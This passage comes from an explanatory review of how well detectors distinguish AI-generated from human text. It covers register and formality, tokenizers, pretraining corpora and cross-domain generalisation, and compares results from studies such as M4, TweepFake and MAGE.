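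They then represented each text by its 67 feature frequencies and measured how far the AI texts were from the human ones as a group. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity within each group to the average similarity between the groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{human},\text{human})} + \overline{k(\text{AI},\text{AI})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{human},\text{AI})}$$

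Here $k$ is the similarity between two texts. It equals 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 as the features differ more. The bars denote averages over pairs of texts. If AI and human texts had the same distribution of features, the three terms would cancel out, apart from sampling error.

The squared distance between two random samples of 600 human texts was at most about 0.0025 in every register. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in every register. The distance was many times this baseline for conversation but much closer to it for wikiHow instructions, which suggests that AI text stands out most in casual language.

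However, the distances are comparable only within a register, because Nieth and colleagues set the scale separately for each one. They divided each feature by its standard deviation among human texts in that register, and also chose how quickly similarity falls with distance from those texts. For example, if AI texts had three extra contractions per 1,000 words, the difference would count as three standard deviations in a register where the standard deviation among human texts is one contraction, but only a third of a standard deviation where it is nine.

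Classifier accuracy doesn't have this problem. Nieth and colleagues also trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) for each register, using only the 67 features, and tested each one on texts not used in training.

| Register | Human texts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | transcripts of recorded speech | 98.8% | 0.999 |
| News | BBC articles | 95.4% | 0.992 |
| Academic writing | introductions to conference papers | 95.1% | 0.989 |
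| Instructions | wikiHow articles | 92.0% | 0.981 |
| Fiction | stories from a Reddit forum | 92.3% | 0.970 |

Formality doesn't explain this order. Conversation, the least formal register, is the easiest to classify, but news and academic writing come next, ahead of instructions and fiction. All the AUROCs are high, so register makes little difference at this length if the classifier is trained on the same register it is tested on. A single classifier trained on all five registers had an AUROC of only 0.949, which suggests that the signs of AI authorship partly depend on the register.

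Conversation is an imperfect substitute for social-media posts. Transcripts keep the hesitations and false starts of real speech, but the models weren't prompted to include these. They may have written tidy dialogue, which would be easy to tell from a transcript.

The feature counts support the idea that models drift toward formal writing. In nearly every register, all the models used longer words and more nominalisations, present participle clauses and attributive adjectives than people did. In conversation, every model's text was less involved than the human speech. Showing a model up to three human examples usually brought its writing only a little closer to human writing.

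The results only partly support the argument about human variety. In four of the registers, AI texts mostly varied less than human ones, as the argument assumes. But in conversation, where human variety should matter most, the AI texts varied more.

### How far instruction tuning shifts style

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the easier task of continuing an existing text in the same style. They split texts from a varied corpus of British English in two, gave a model the first 500 words of each, and compared its continuation with the real second part on Biber's dimensions.

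People's style also changes within a text, and the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. A high value means that the shift is large compared with the uncertainty in that difference, but readers may not notice it.

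Most models made the text more informational (the first dimension) and its references more explicit (the third), but hardly changed how narrative it was. The third dimension was the hardest to imitate. Social-media posts rely heavily on words whose meaning depends on the situation ("here", "again", "this thing"), so an AI post that states everything explicitly could stand out, although the corpus study did not test this on posts.

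The base version of Llama 3.1, which has no instruction tuning, followed the human style best. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. An earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, had a similar result. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often, while base versions of Llama were closer to human writing. Since most people use instruction-tuned chatbots, the drift probably affects most AI text that detectors check.

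Tuning doesn't shift all genres equally. Milička and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that only continues text with the chat version. Fiction moved on the first two dimensions, while press and academic texts stayed roughly in place. They describe the chat version's fiction as more skewed, so tuning may exaggerate an informal style as well as flatten it. The comparison is between two AI models, so it doesn't show which genre ended up further from human writing.

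Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared student essays and Wikipedia entries with versions written by ChatGPT-3.5. The human essays differed clearly from the human entries in how often they used 27 common function words, such as "that" and "not". With one of the two prompts, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable from each other on the main pattern of variation, and both were closer to human Wikipedia entries than to human essays.

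A detector that relied on this pattern would be less accurate on encyclopedia entries than on essays. But Dentella and colleagues found a second pattern that separated ChatGPT from people in both registers. ChatGPT used more nominalisations and more phrases joined by "and" than people did, and fewer adverbs and passives. Passives are common in formal human writing, so ChatGPT was formal in a different way from people. A detector that relied on the second pattern might do equally well on essays and encyclopedia entries.

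### Imitations of casual posts

AI imitations of real posts also keep recognisable traits. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) had nine open models imitate replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Classifiers identified the AI replies with 70% to 80% accuracy, and emotional language was the clearest sign. The imitations were most convincing on X and least on Reddit. Settings that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the human replies, so a spammer who wants to sound human might have to post less relevant replies.

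*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise found that human and AI replies on X differed consistently in grammar and meaning. Classifiers did particularly well on replies generated by prompting alone.

The 70% to 80% accuracy is well below the 92% or more that Nieth and colleagues report, but the difference is weak evidence about the effect of formality because replies are much shorter than 400 tokens and the classifiers and prompts were different. A fair test would compare casual posts and news items of the same length from the same models, but the only written posts in the register study are Reddit fiction.

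### Readability, adverbs and sentence length

In an early study of style and detection, *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024) found that hard-to-read text was easier to classify. They sorted test texts by properties such as readability and checked how well detectors classified each group. Their main detector, LR-GLTR, is a logistic regression on 14 features that describe how highly a language model ranks each word.

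One version of the detector was trained on scientific papers and tested on student essays. It missed very few of the AI essays that were hardest to read, and missed more as the essays became easier. But it misclassified many human essays at every level of difficulty. Harder text therefore mainly helped the detector catch AI essays, and did not protect people who write in a difficult style from being misclassified.

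On abstracts of scientific papers, which are similar in length, the F1 score for human text fell to zero as sentences got longer, while the score for AI text became nearly perfect. This suggests a bias toward labeling almost all text with long sentences as AI-generated. F1 also fell as the share of adverbs rose, from 0.4 to 0 for human text and from 0.6 to 0.3 for AI text.

Binoculars' F1 scores for both human and AI text fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 as sentences got longer. This runs against Doughman and colleagues' general finding that detectors do well on complex text, because longer sentences make text harder to read on the scale they used.

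These scores also depend on how many human and AI texts are in each group. For example, the group with the highest share of nouns contained only AI texts. The detectors and AI models are also now old. LR-GLTR was weak outside its training material, with an average F1 of 0.60 on the essays. Nieth and colleagues' later results suggest that much of the weakness on easy text was not inherent. When the texts were equal in length and the training data was in the right register, even a simple classifier was 92% accurate on wikiHow instructions and Reddit stories.

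### Predictable and polished human writing

The best-known false positives in formal settings come from writers with limited English. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on human essays. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their words were easier for a language model to predict.

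Liang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. Detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it gave them richer, more native-sounding words, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. The essays were flagged because of predictable wording rather than formality, and the richer vocabulary may even have made the TOEFL essays more formal. A plain school essay and a formulaic legal notice can both be predictable, although they differ greatly in formality.

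Text length may also affect this bias. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum. Janga and Zhan's length formula may explain this. A writer's score varies less around its average in longer texts, so more text makes a false positive less likely if that average is high but still below the threshold, and more likely if it is above. Turnitin's result would fit the first case, but it is the company's finding about its own product.

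Groups of writers who differ in language ability can also differ in topic and education. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by comparing 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions of the same documents that professional editors had corrected. Most were academic manuscripts and application essays. Jeong works for Wordvice, an editing company. Because each comparison used the same document, author and topic stayed nearly constant. Length did too, since editing changed the median document length by only 6.5 words.

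Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on both versions. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of seven detectors flagged. Nearly all of these documents predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | word probabilities | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
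| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | trained | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | trained | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | trained | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5, so a false-positive rate near 100% mostly shows that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for that detector. The rates themselves therefore mean little, but the changes in them are more informative. The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more human documents and made MAGE flag fewer. Another table in the same work gives somewhat different figures for these years, with a fall of 13 percentage points for MAGE instead of 9, but the rates move in the same directions.

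Heavier editing had a larger effect. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. The average score from Entropy, a detector based on how uncertain the language model is at each word, fell by 0.01 in the least edited fifth but rose by 0.03 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained only about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, at most.

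The edits also left the documents about as formal as before. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, the average word became 0.06 letters longer, the average sentence became 0.8 words shorter, and the reading level stayed at about grade 14.5. Park and colleagues therefore measured the effect of polish within formal writing, not the difference between formal and casual text. They tested no AI text, so their results cover false positives but not how well detectors separate human from AI writing.

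The effect of a writer's skill in English also differs between detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) found several different rankings of proficiency groups across ten detectors. The least proficient group ranked first with Binoculars and fourth of five with DetectGPT.

A detector's false-positive rate can differ greatly between two kinds of formal text. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports that a trained detector flagged 17% of human-written Wikipedia introductions (339 of 2,000) but only one of 1,199 short local news items. Formal structure is one possible reason, but the news items were also short, and the AI versions in the two sets came from different models. The detector flagged few news items of either kind, missing more than half of the AI ones, so it may simply have given higher scores to everything in the Wikipedia set, human and AI alike. A second detector flagged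 43% of the same human news items.

### Reviews, news and encyclopedia entries at equal length

Janga and Zhan cut news items, Amazon reviews and Wikipedia entries to the same number of tokens, which allows a direct comparison of formal and informal text. At each length, they used one threshold for all three sources, set for an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the share of AI passages each detector caught.

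| Detector | Tokens | AI news | AI reviews | AI encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 50 | 11.9% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Log-rank | 50 | 11.4% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Binoculars | 50 | 13.5% | 41.4% | 10.5% |
| Log-likelihood | 200 | 53.8% | 25.7% | 46.0% |
| Log-rank | 200 | 52.9% | 27.5% | 45.7% |
| Binoculars | 200 | 42.3% | 85.4% | 33.8% |

At 200 tokens, Binoculars detects 85% of AI reviews but only 42% of AI news, while log-likelihood detects 26% of the reviews and 54% of the news. Both detectors were tested on the same passages, so neither length nor the AI models that wrote the passages can explain why Binoculars does better on reviews and log-likelihood does better on news. Testing log-likelihood alone would suggest that formal AI text is easier to detect, and testing Binoculars alone would suggest that it is harder.

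These rates do not measure how well a detector separates human from AI text in each source. When every source shares one threshold, a detector can catch more AI reviews because they differ more from human reviews, or because it gives higher scores to all reviews, including human ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires the false-positive rate for each source.

The true-positive rate can be misleading on its own. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector caught almost the same share of AI text in news (11.9%) and encyclopedia entries (12.3%), but it wrongly flagged 0.8% of human news passages and 13.2% of human encyclopedia passages. It was therefore useful on news but no better than guessing on encyclopedia entries.

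The overall false-positive rate of 4.9% implies a rate of about 0.6% for human reviews. If scores in each source are normally distributed with equal spread, the average AI passage scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the average human one for news, 0.8 for reviews and zero for encyclopedia entries. News and encyclopedia entries are both formal, yet the gap is largest for news and smallest for encyclopedia entries, so formality is a poor predictor of how well even a single detector separates AI text from human text.

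The test set has too little human news at 200 tokens for the same calculation. Only 102 news items were that long, and 26 of them were in the test set, so one false positive changes the rate by almost four percentage points. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% would flag none of the 26 about a quarter of the time. The AI news rates are consistent with a sample of 104 passages, four for each human item. That is enough to show that Binoculars caught far fewer AI news passages than AI reviews, but not that it separates human and AI news less well.

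The two detectors may disagree because only Binoculars corrects for how predictable the text is at each point, so a change in register can raise one score and lower the other.

The difficulty of other kinds of text also varies between detectors. *LLMTrace* (2025) tested two detectors that locate AI-written passages within a text. Poetry was the hardest kind of text for one and among the easiest for the other. Both did well on paper abstracts, which are formal, and on reviews, which usually are not. Articles and stories were harder for both, but they also tend to be longer, and the detectors missed more AI passages in long texts.

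The effect of formality therefore depends on the detector and can even reverse between detectors. A detector trained on the right register can do well on both formal and casual text, at least at 400 tokens. For a zero-shot detector with one threshold, a change of register can double or halve the share of AI text it catches, and the share is not always higher for formal text. OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector, which did worse on news than on reviews in Jabarian and Imas's audit, is thus not the only exception to the common claim that formal writing is easier to detect.

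## How does the text a detector's model was pretrained on affect it?

Most detectors rely on a language model pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, which usually contains far more web pages, books and journalism than tweets. This could make detectors less accurate on posts than on news articles. Direct evidence is limited, because the measured effects are mostly small and the published comparisons change the model's design, its vocabulary or the test material along with the pretraining text.

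The mismatch should also affect the two main types of detector differently. A trained detector gets a vocabulary and a set of features from the pretrained model, and fine-tuning on labelled posts can partly make up for what is missing. A zero-shot detector is not fine-tuned, so its score depends directly on how familiar the scoring model is with that kind of text.

### How a tokenizer splits slang, hashtags and emoji

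Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words in the sample become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. A vocabulary built from news would probably contain "council" as one token, but it might split "#fareincrease" into "#", "fare", "incre" and "ase". The crying emoji in the invented bus-fare post is four bytes long, so it can need up to four tokens. Some older tokenizers replace every emoji missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, which makes a crying face and a laughing face identical.

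In *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) built a vocabulary of 64,000 pieces from tweets. They also turned emoji into words and replaced every user name and link with a standard token. An average tweet then took 25 tokens, or about 1.3 for each word or symbol. Researchers usually make such changes because a model should perform better when its tokenizer breaks words into fewer pieces, as *RoBERTweet* (2023) explains in describing a model for Romanian tweets.

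In a zero-shot detector, splitting a word into several tokens also changes the average log-probability. Suppose a scoring model gives a slang word a probability of 0.001. If the word is one token, it contributes a single value of −6.91 to the average. Another model might give the word the same probability but split it into three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Their logarithms still add up to −6.91, but the detector now divides by two more tokens. If the nine other tokens in the post average −3, the score is −3.39 with the whole word and −2.83 with the split one.

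That difference of 0.56 is larger than the 0.46 gap Janga and Zhan measured between human and AI passages of 200 tokens, so splitting can make a human post look more machine-written. In practice, though, a model that splits a slang word will often also give it a lower probability, which makes the post look more human-written.

### How familiarity moves a zero-shot score

The average log-likelihood of a kind of text has two parts. One is the text's entropy $H$, the average surprise that would remain even for a perfect model of that text. The other is the extra surprise $D$ that arises because the scoring model's probabilities differ from the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative). With $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the human and AI averages, as before,

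$$\mu_0 = -(H_0 + D_0), \qquad \mu_1 = -(H_1 + D_1)$$

and the per-token separation is

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = (H_0 - H_1) + (D_0 - D_1)$$

If a scoring model's pretraining text included little that resembles social-media posts, $D_0$ (for human posts) and $D_1$ (for AI posts) are both large. When they grow by the same amount, the separation stays the same but every post scores lower, so a threshold set on news flags few human posts and misses most AI ones. If the model predicts real users' slang poorly but a chatbot's tidier imitation well, $D_0$ grows more than $D_1$ and detection gets easier. Pretraining text that differs from posts can therefore raise or lower accuracy, even if the threshold is reset for posts.

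A threshold chosen for one scoring model may not suit another. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) scored human and ChatGPT answers from the HC3 collection with several models. With GPT-2 Small, the median log-likelihood was −3.79 for human answers and −2.43 for AI answers. With GPT-2 XL, about thirteen times as large, the medians were −3.27 and −1.85. Both rose by more than 0.5, while the gap between them grew by only 0.06. A threshold halfway between the GPT-2 Small medians, at −3.11, would be just above the human median for GPT-2 XL, so it would flag far more human answers with the larger model. Model size caused this shift, but a change of pretraining text could have the same effect.

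Binoculars divides a text's surprise by the expected surprise, which should cancel some of the effect of unfamiliarity, but it does not cancel all of it. When Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on languages that are rare in web data, it flagged few human texts but classified much of the AI text as human. They suggested that a pair of models better at those languages would catch more of the AI text. They also scored random sequences of tokens that no language model is likely to write. The scores averaged about 1.35, further from the machine range than ordinary human text, which averages about 1.

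In the audit by Dutta and colleagues, Binoculars flagged 15% to 21% of human Reddit comments. It would have flagged very few if English posts were unfamiliar in the same way, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main cause of its errors there, though it could still contribute to missed AI posts.

### Memorised human text

A detector can also misclassify human writing that its model has memorised, as Binoculars did when it labelled the US Constitution machine-written. The scoring model gave the actual next token in the Constitution a geometric mean probability of about one in two, compared with about one in eighteen for the passage from *Crime and Punishment*.

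Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and the detector misclassified three of them as machine-generated, including the Constitution, which had the most machine-like score. They argue that this behaviour is consistent, because a language model is likely to produce a text it has memorised. Such a flag may even be useful in a search for plagiarism.

*Findings of the RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection* (2022) summarises research by Carlini and colleagues, which found that memorisation increases with model size. A larger scoring model could therefore make more of these errors. Among news articles, agency stories and speeches that many sites reprint are the most likely to be affected. Most social-media posts appear only once, but song lyrics and copied jokes would be at risk. No one seems to have measured how often these errors occur in either domain.

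Trained detectors can also misclassify predictable human text. In *MAGE* (2023), the human texts that a trained detector wrongly flagged tended to have low perplexity, while the AI texts it missed tended to have higher perplexity than those it caught. This is a correlation, so the detector may have responded to some other feature of predictable writing.

### What RoBERTa and BERTweet learned from

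RoBERTa and BERTweet are a useful pair because they share an architecture and most of a training procedure.

| | RoBERTa-base | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | books, Wikipedia, news, stories and other web text | 850 million English tweets, 2012 to early 2020 |
| Amount | 160 GB | 80 GB |
| Vocabulary | about 50,000 pieces | 64,000 pieces |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 128 tokens |

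Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned BERTweet and RoBERTa in the same way on tweet tasks, and averaged five runs for each. BERTweet labelled parts of speech more accurately on all three test sets, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. It detected irony with 78.2% accuracy, against 74.0% for RoBERTa, but the two were almost equal on sentiment, at 71.7% and 71.6%. So pretraining on tweets can help with tweets, even with half as much pretraining text, but the gain depends on the task, and none of these tasks was AI-text detection.

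Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing slang and misspellings with dictionary forms before the models processed the tweets, but this generally did not help. It would probably work poorly for a detector too, because it removes some of the differences between human and AI writing.

### Wikipedia and arXiv in M4

The claim that a detector's pretraining affects its accuracy in different domains comes largely from Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*. They trained detectors on text from one AI model and tested them on text from that model and others, doing this separately for Wikipedia articles and arXiv abstracts. RoBERTa was more accurate on Wikipedia than on arXiv, and they suggested this was because it had seen Wikipedia in pretraining. Their results for other detectors can help test this explanation.

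| Detector | Average accuracy, arXiv | Average accuracy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| ELECTRA (another pretrained model) | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| Stylistic features | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| LR-GLTR (word ranks from a language model) | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| NELA (features designed for analysing news) | 73.7% | 64.3% |

The stylistic detector, which uses features such as punctuation counts and word lengths, has no pretraining. It also did better on Wikipedia, by 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 for RoBERTa, so some of RoBERTa's gain could come from Wikipedia texts being easier to classify. But two of the five detectors did worse on Wikipedia, and RoBERTa's errors fell by about 85%, compared with 12% for the stylistic detector. Exposure to Wikipedia during pretraining may therefore still have contributed.

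When RoBERTa was trained and tested on ChatGPT's text, the order reversed, with 100% accuracy on arXiv and 99.7% on Wikipedia. Both scores are so high that an advantage from pretraining would be hard to see. The arXiv and Wikipedia texts also differ in topic, style and how the AI text was made. Wang and colleagues used two prompts for Wikipedia and five for arXiv, which probably made the arXiv text more varied. That would make the arXiv test harder regardless of RoBERTa's pretraining.

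RoBERTa's 99.4% average seems hard to reconcile with another result in M4. Wang and colleagues write that every detector caught less than half of the AI text when one model, BLOOMz, wrote only the training texts or only the test texts. With four AI models, that applies to six of the sixteen pairings of training and test model, so no detector's average over all of them could exceed about 91%. Either RoBERTa's average covers something else, or the statement about BLOOMz has exceptions. In both cases, M4 is weak evidence that pretraining exposure caused the difference.

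### AI-written tweets

Pretraining on tweets doesn't seem essential for detecting tweets written by bots. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2021) tested 13 detectors on 25,572 tweets, half from 17 people and half from 23 bots that imitated them. RoBERTa, which wasn't pretrained on tweets, was the most accurate, at 89.6%. BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, reached 89.1%. The best detector without pretraining, a network that processes single characters, reached 85.1%.

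Pretraining on general text was evidently useful for judging tweets. Pretraining on tweets might help further, but Fagni and colleagues didn't test a model pretrained that way. RoBERTa's lead over BERT is only about 13 of roughly 2,560 test tweets, which could easily be chance.

Another character-based network, with no pretraining, caught more of the GPT-2 tweets than any other detector, which seems to count against pretrained models. However, it also flagged 26% of human tweets, compared with 11% for RoBERTa, so it may have caught more GPT-2 tweets simply because it flags tweets more readily. The bots are also very old by now, and many used methods much simpler than GPT-2.

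In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) compared BERTweet, which was pretrained on tweets, with DeBERTaV3, a newer model for general text. They tested both on tweets generated by GPT-4o and eight versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. For each AI model, they fine-tuned both detectors on the same 7,088 tweets, tested them on another 886 and averaged the results of five runs.

BERTweet had a higher F1 score than DeBERTaV3 on six of the nine sets of tweets. Its largest lead was 0.027, on GPT-4o's tweets, and DeBERTaV3's largest was 0.017, on Qwen2's. Averaged over all nine sets, BERTweet scored 0.883 and DeBERTaV3 0.878. The scores depended far more on which AI model generated the tweets, with BERTweet's ranging from 0.76 to 0.94.

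This near tie does not show that pretraining text is unimportant. DeBERTaV3 has a different design and was pretrained on a different task, spotting replaced words instead of filling in hidden ones. It has 86 million parameters in its main layers and another 98 million for its vocabulary, according to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). A better design could have offset a disadvantage from its pretraining text. Tuck and Verma also converted emoji to words for both detectors, which removed one difficulty that tweets pose for a general vocabulary.

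### Newer tests that keep the labelled data fixed

More recent work offers cleaner comparisons, though few involve posts. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models on HC3, then on ELI5, a set of Reddit answers with AI versions generated by Mistral-7B. They matched the human and AI answers in length to within 20%. The table gives AUROCs, with the training set named before the test set.

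| Pretrained model | HC3, HC3 | HC3, ELI5 | ELI5, ELI5 | ELI5, HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.931 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.932 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |

BERT and RoBERTa are the closest match in design, with the same number and width of layers. RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text, including news and web pages, and it scored higher than BERT in all four tests. The largest difference was on an unfamiliar test set, where BERT scored 0.908 and RoBERTa 0.966. That fits the idea that broader pretraining makes a detector more robust.

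RoBERTa's advantage over BERT could also have causes other than the pretraining text. RoBERTa has a different vocabulary and a longer training procedure, and this version of BERT converts all text to lower case, so "AGAIN" and "again" become the same word. DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT that learned from the same text, also beat BERT in every test, so differences of about 0.02 can evidently arise without any change in the pretraining text.

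The best threshold also depended on the pretrained model. After training on HC3, DeBERTaV3 gave human ELI5 answers an average score of 0.85 out of 1, while DistilBERT gave them 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTaV3 classified only 57% of the ELI5 answers correctly, compared with 88% for DistilBERT, even though DeBERTaV3's AUROC was 0.876. Baidya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to HC3's formal register, but about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The numerical difficulties they report in training DeBERTaV3 are another possible cause.

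Other studies rank the models differently, so a detector's ranking in one study is weak evidence of how its pretraining text affects it. DeBERTa did best in *HACo-Det* (2025), ahead of RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA, on text that people and AI had written together. ModernBERT outperformed both RoBERTa and DeBERTa in *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), but its newer design could account for this as well as its pretraining corpus of two trillion tokens. *Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports almost no change in performance on reviews, *New York Times* material and a mixed benchmark when a general-purpose text encoder was replaced with one four times as large.

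For zero-shot detectors, Baidya and colleagues compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, whose pretraining mixture includes more academic papers, books and code.

| Scoring model | Parameters | AUROC, HC3 | AUROC, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.892 | 0.931 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.900 | 0.926 |

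GPT-Neo was slightly better than GPT-2 models of similar size on HC3 and slightly worse on ELI5, by about 0.01 or less. But the two families predicted the test texts about equally well. The median perplexity of human HC3 answers was 44 with GPT-2 Small and 47 with the small GPT-Neo, and 26 with the large GPT-2 and 27 with the large GPT-Neo. Switching between the families therefore hardly tested how detection changes when the text is unlike what the scoring model was pretrained on.

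### An experiment that would isolate pretraining

To test this decisively, researchers would pretrain one architecture from scratch three times, on equal amounts of news, tweets and a mixture of the two. All three versions would share a vocabulary at first. Repeating the experiment with a separate vocabulary for each corpus would then show how much of any effect comes from the tokenizer. Researchers would fine-tune every version on the same labelled news excerpts and posts, cut to equal lengths, and use the same language models to generate the AI versions of both. None of the human-written test texts could appear in any pretraining corpus, since memorisation could affect the result.

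The quantity to measure is an interaction. If $A$ is the AUROC, with the pretraining text named first and the test text second, it is

$$\Delta = (A_{\text{tweets, posts}} - A_{\text{news, posts}}) - (A_{\text{tweets, news}} - A_{\text{news, news}})$$

Suppose the version pretrained on news scores 0.96 on news and 0.90 on posts, and the version pretrained on tweets scores 0.93 on both. Then $\Delta$ is 0.03 − (−0.03) = 0.06, and pretraining on tweets removes the gap between domains. If one corpus instead raised the scores on news and posts by the same amount, the improvement would cancel out and $\Delta$ would be zero.

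This experiment would cost less with existing models. RoBERTa and BERTweet could be compared on news excerpts and posts of up to 128 tokens, although their vocabularies and amounts of pretraining text differ. *TweetBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that was pretrained further on 140 million tweets and kept the same vocabulary. For a fair comparison, another copy of BERT would need the same amount of further pretraining on news, because extra training might improve detection whatever the text.

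The largest GPT-2 and GROVER models are a natural pair for testing the effect of pretraining text on a scoring model. Both have 1.5 billion parameters, but GPT-2 was trained on 40 GB of general web text and GROVER on 120 GB of news, according to Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*. Running both on the same human and AI texts would show whether a model trained only on news is worse at separating human from AI social-media posts, or only needs a different threshold for them.

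## How well does a detector trained on one kind of text work on another?

A detector trained on one kind of text usually does worse on another. The loss ranges from slight to almost total, and swapping the training and test domains can change it greatly. A detector learns the language in general from pretraining, but the labelled examples determine which differences between human and AI writing it relies on, and some of those differences exist in only one domain.

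If a detector's scores all rise or fall together in a new domain, setting a new threshold on human texts from that domain is enough to correct the problem. If the AUROC falls, no threshold can make up for the loss, and the detector needs new training data or a different method.

### Cues that hold in only one domain

Fine-tuning makes a detector rely more on any cue that separates the human and AI texts in its training data, even if the cue has little to do with how language models write. Suppose that in a hypothetical news collection, 80% of the human articles quote a named person but only 20% of the AI articles do. A detector that learns this difference will give a higher AI score to any text without such a quotation. Hardly any social-media posts quote a named person, so nearly every post gets the higher score, whether a person or a model wrote it. The AUROC stays about the same, but many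 human posts now exceed the threshold for being labelled AI.

Punctuation can do more damage than topic words when a detector is used on a new kind of text. Suppose exclamation marks appear in 10% of AI articles and 2% of human ones, but in 20% of AI posts and 40% of human posts. A detector trained on the articles treats an exclamation mark as a sign of AI. On posts, this raises the scores of human texts more often than those of AI texts, so the AUROC falls. Topic words usually just stop helping. If the AI articles covered newer events than the human ones, the detector may have learned to treat the word "tariff" as a sign of AI, which doesn't help it classify a post about football.

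Cleaning the data removes only the obvious cues. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) deleted stock openings such as "Certainly!", section titles, bullet points and asterisks from their AI texts, and emoji and web addresses from their human texts. Their detectors were still nearly perfect on the domain they were trained on and still failed on others. Accuracy fell as low as 57% (guessing would give 50%) when a detector trained on scientific abstracts was tested on news articles. Detectors trained on product reviews or on answers to questions did better on news. Because the paper reports accuracy but not AUROC, the 57% could reflect poor ranking of the texts, a misplaced threshold or both.

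### Nine sources for training, the tenth for testing

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten sources. They fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on nine sources and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each source in turn. The AI-generated texts came from the same pool of 27 models throughout, so the main change was the kind of text.

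| Source left out of training | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.975 | 69.2% |
| Reddit fiction | 0.971 | 55.2% |
| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 0.957 | 66.2% |
| Scientific writing | 0.953 | 72.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 50.8% |
| Short technology news | 0.933 | 62.6% |
| Descriptions of everyday activities | 0.930 | 60.2% |
| Five-sentence stories | 0.865 | 37.4% |
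| BBC news | 0.825 | 27.4% |
| Average | 0.934 | 58.8% |

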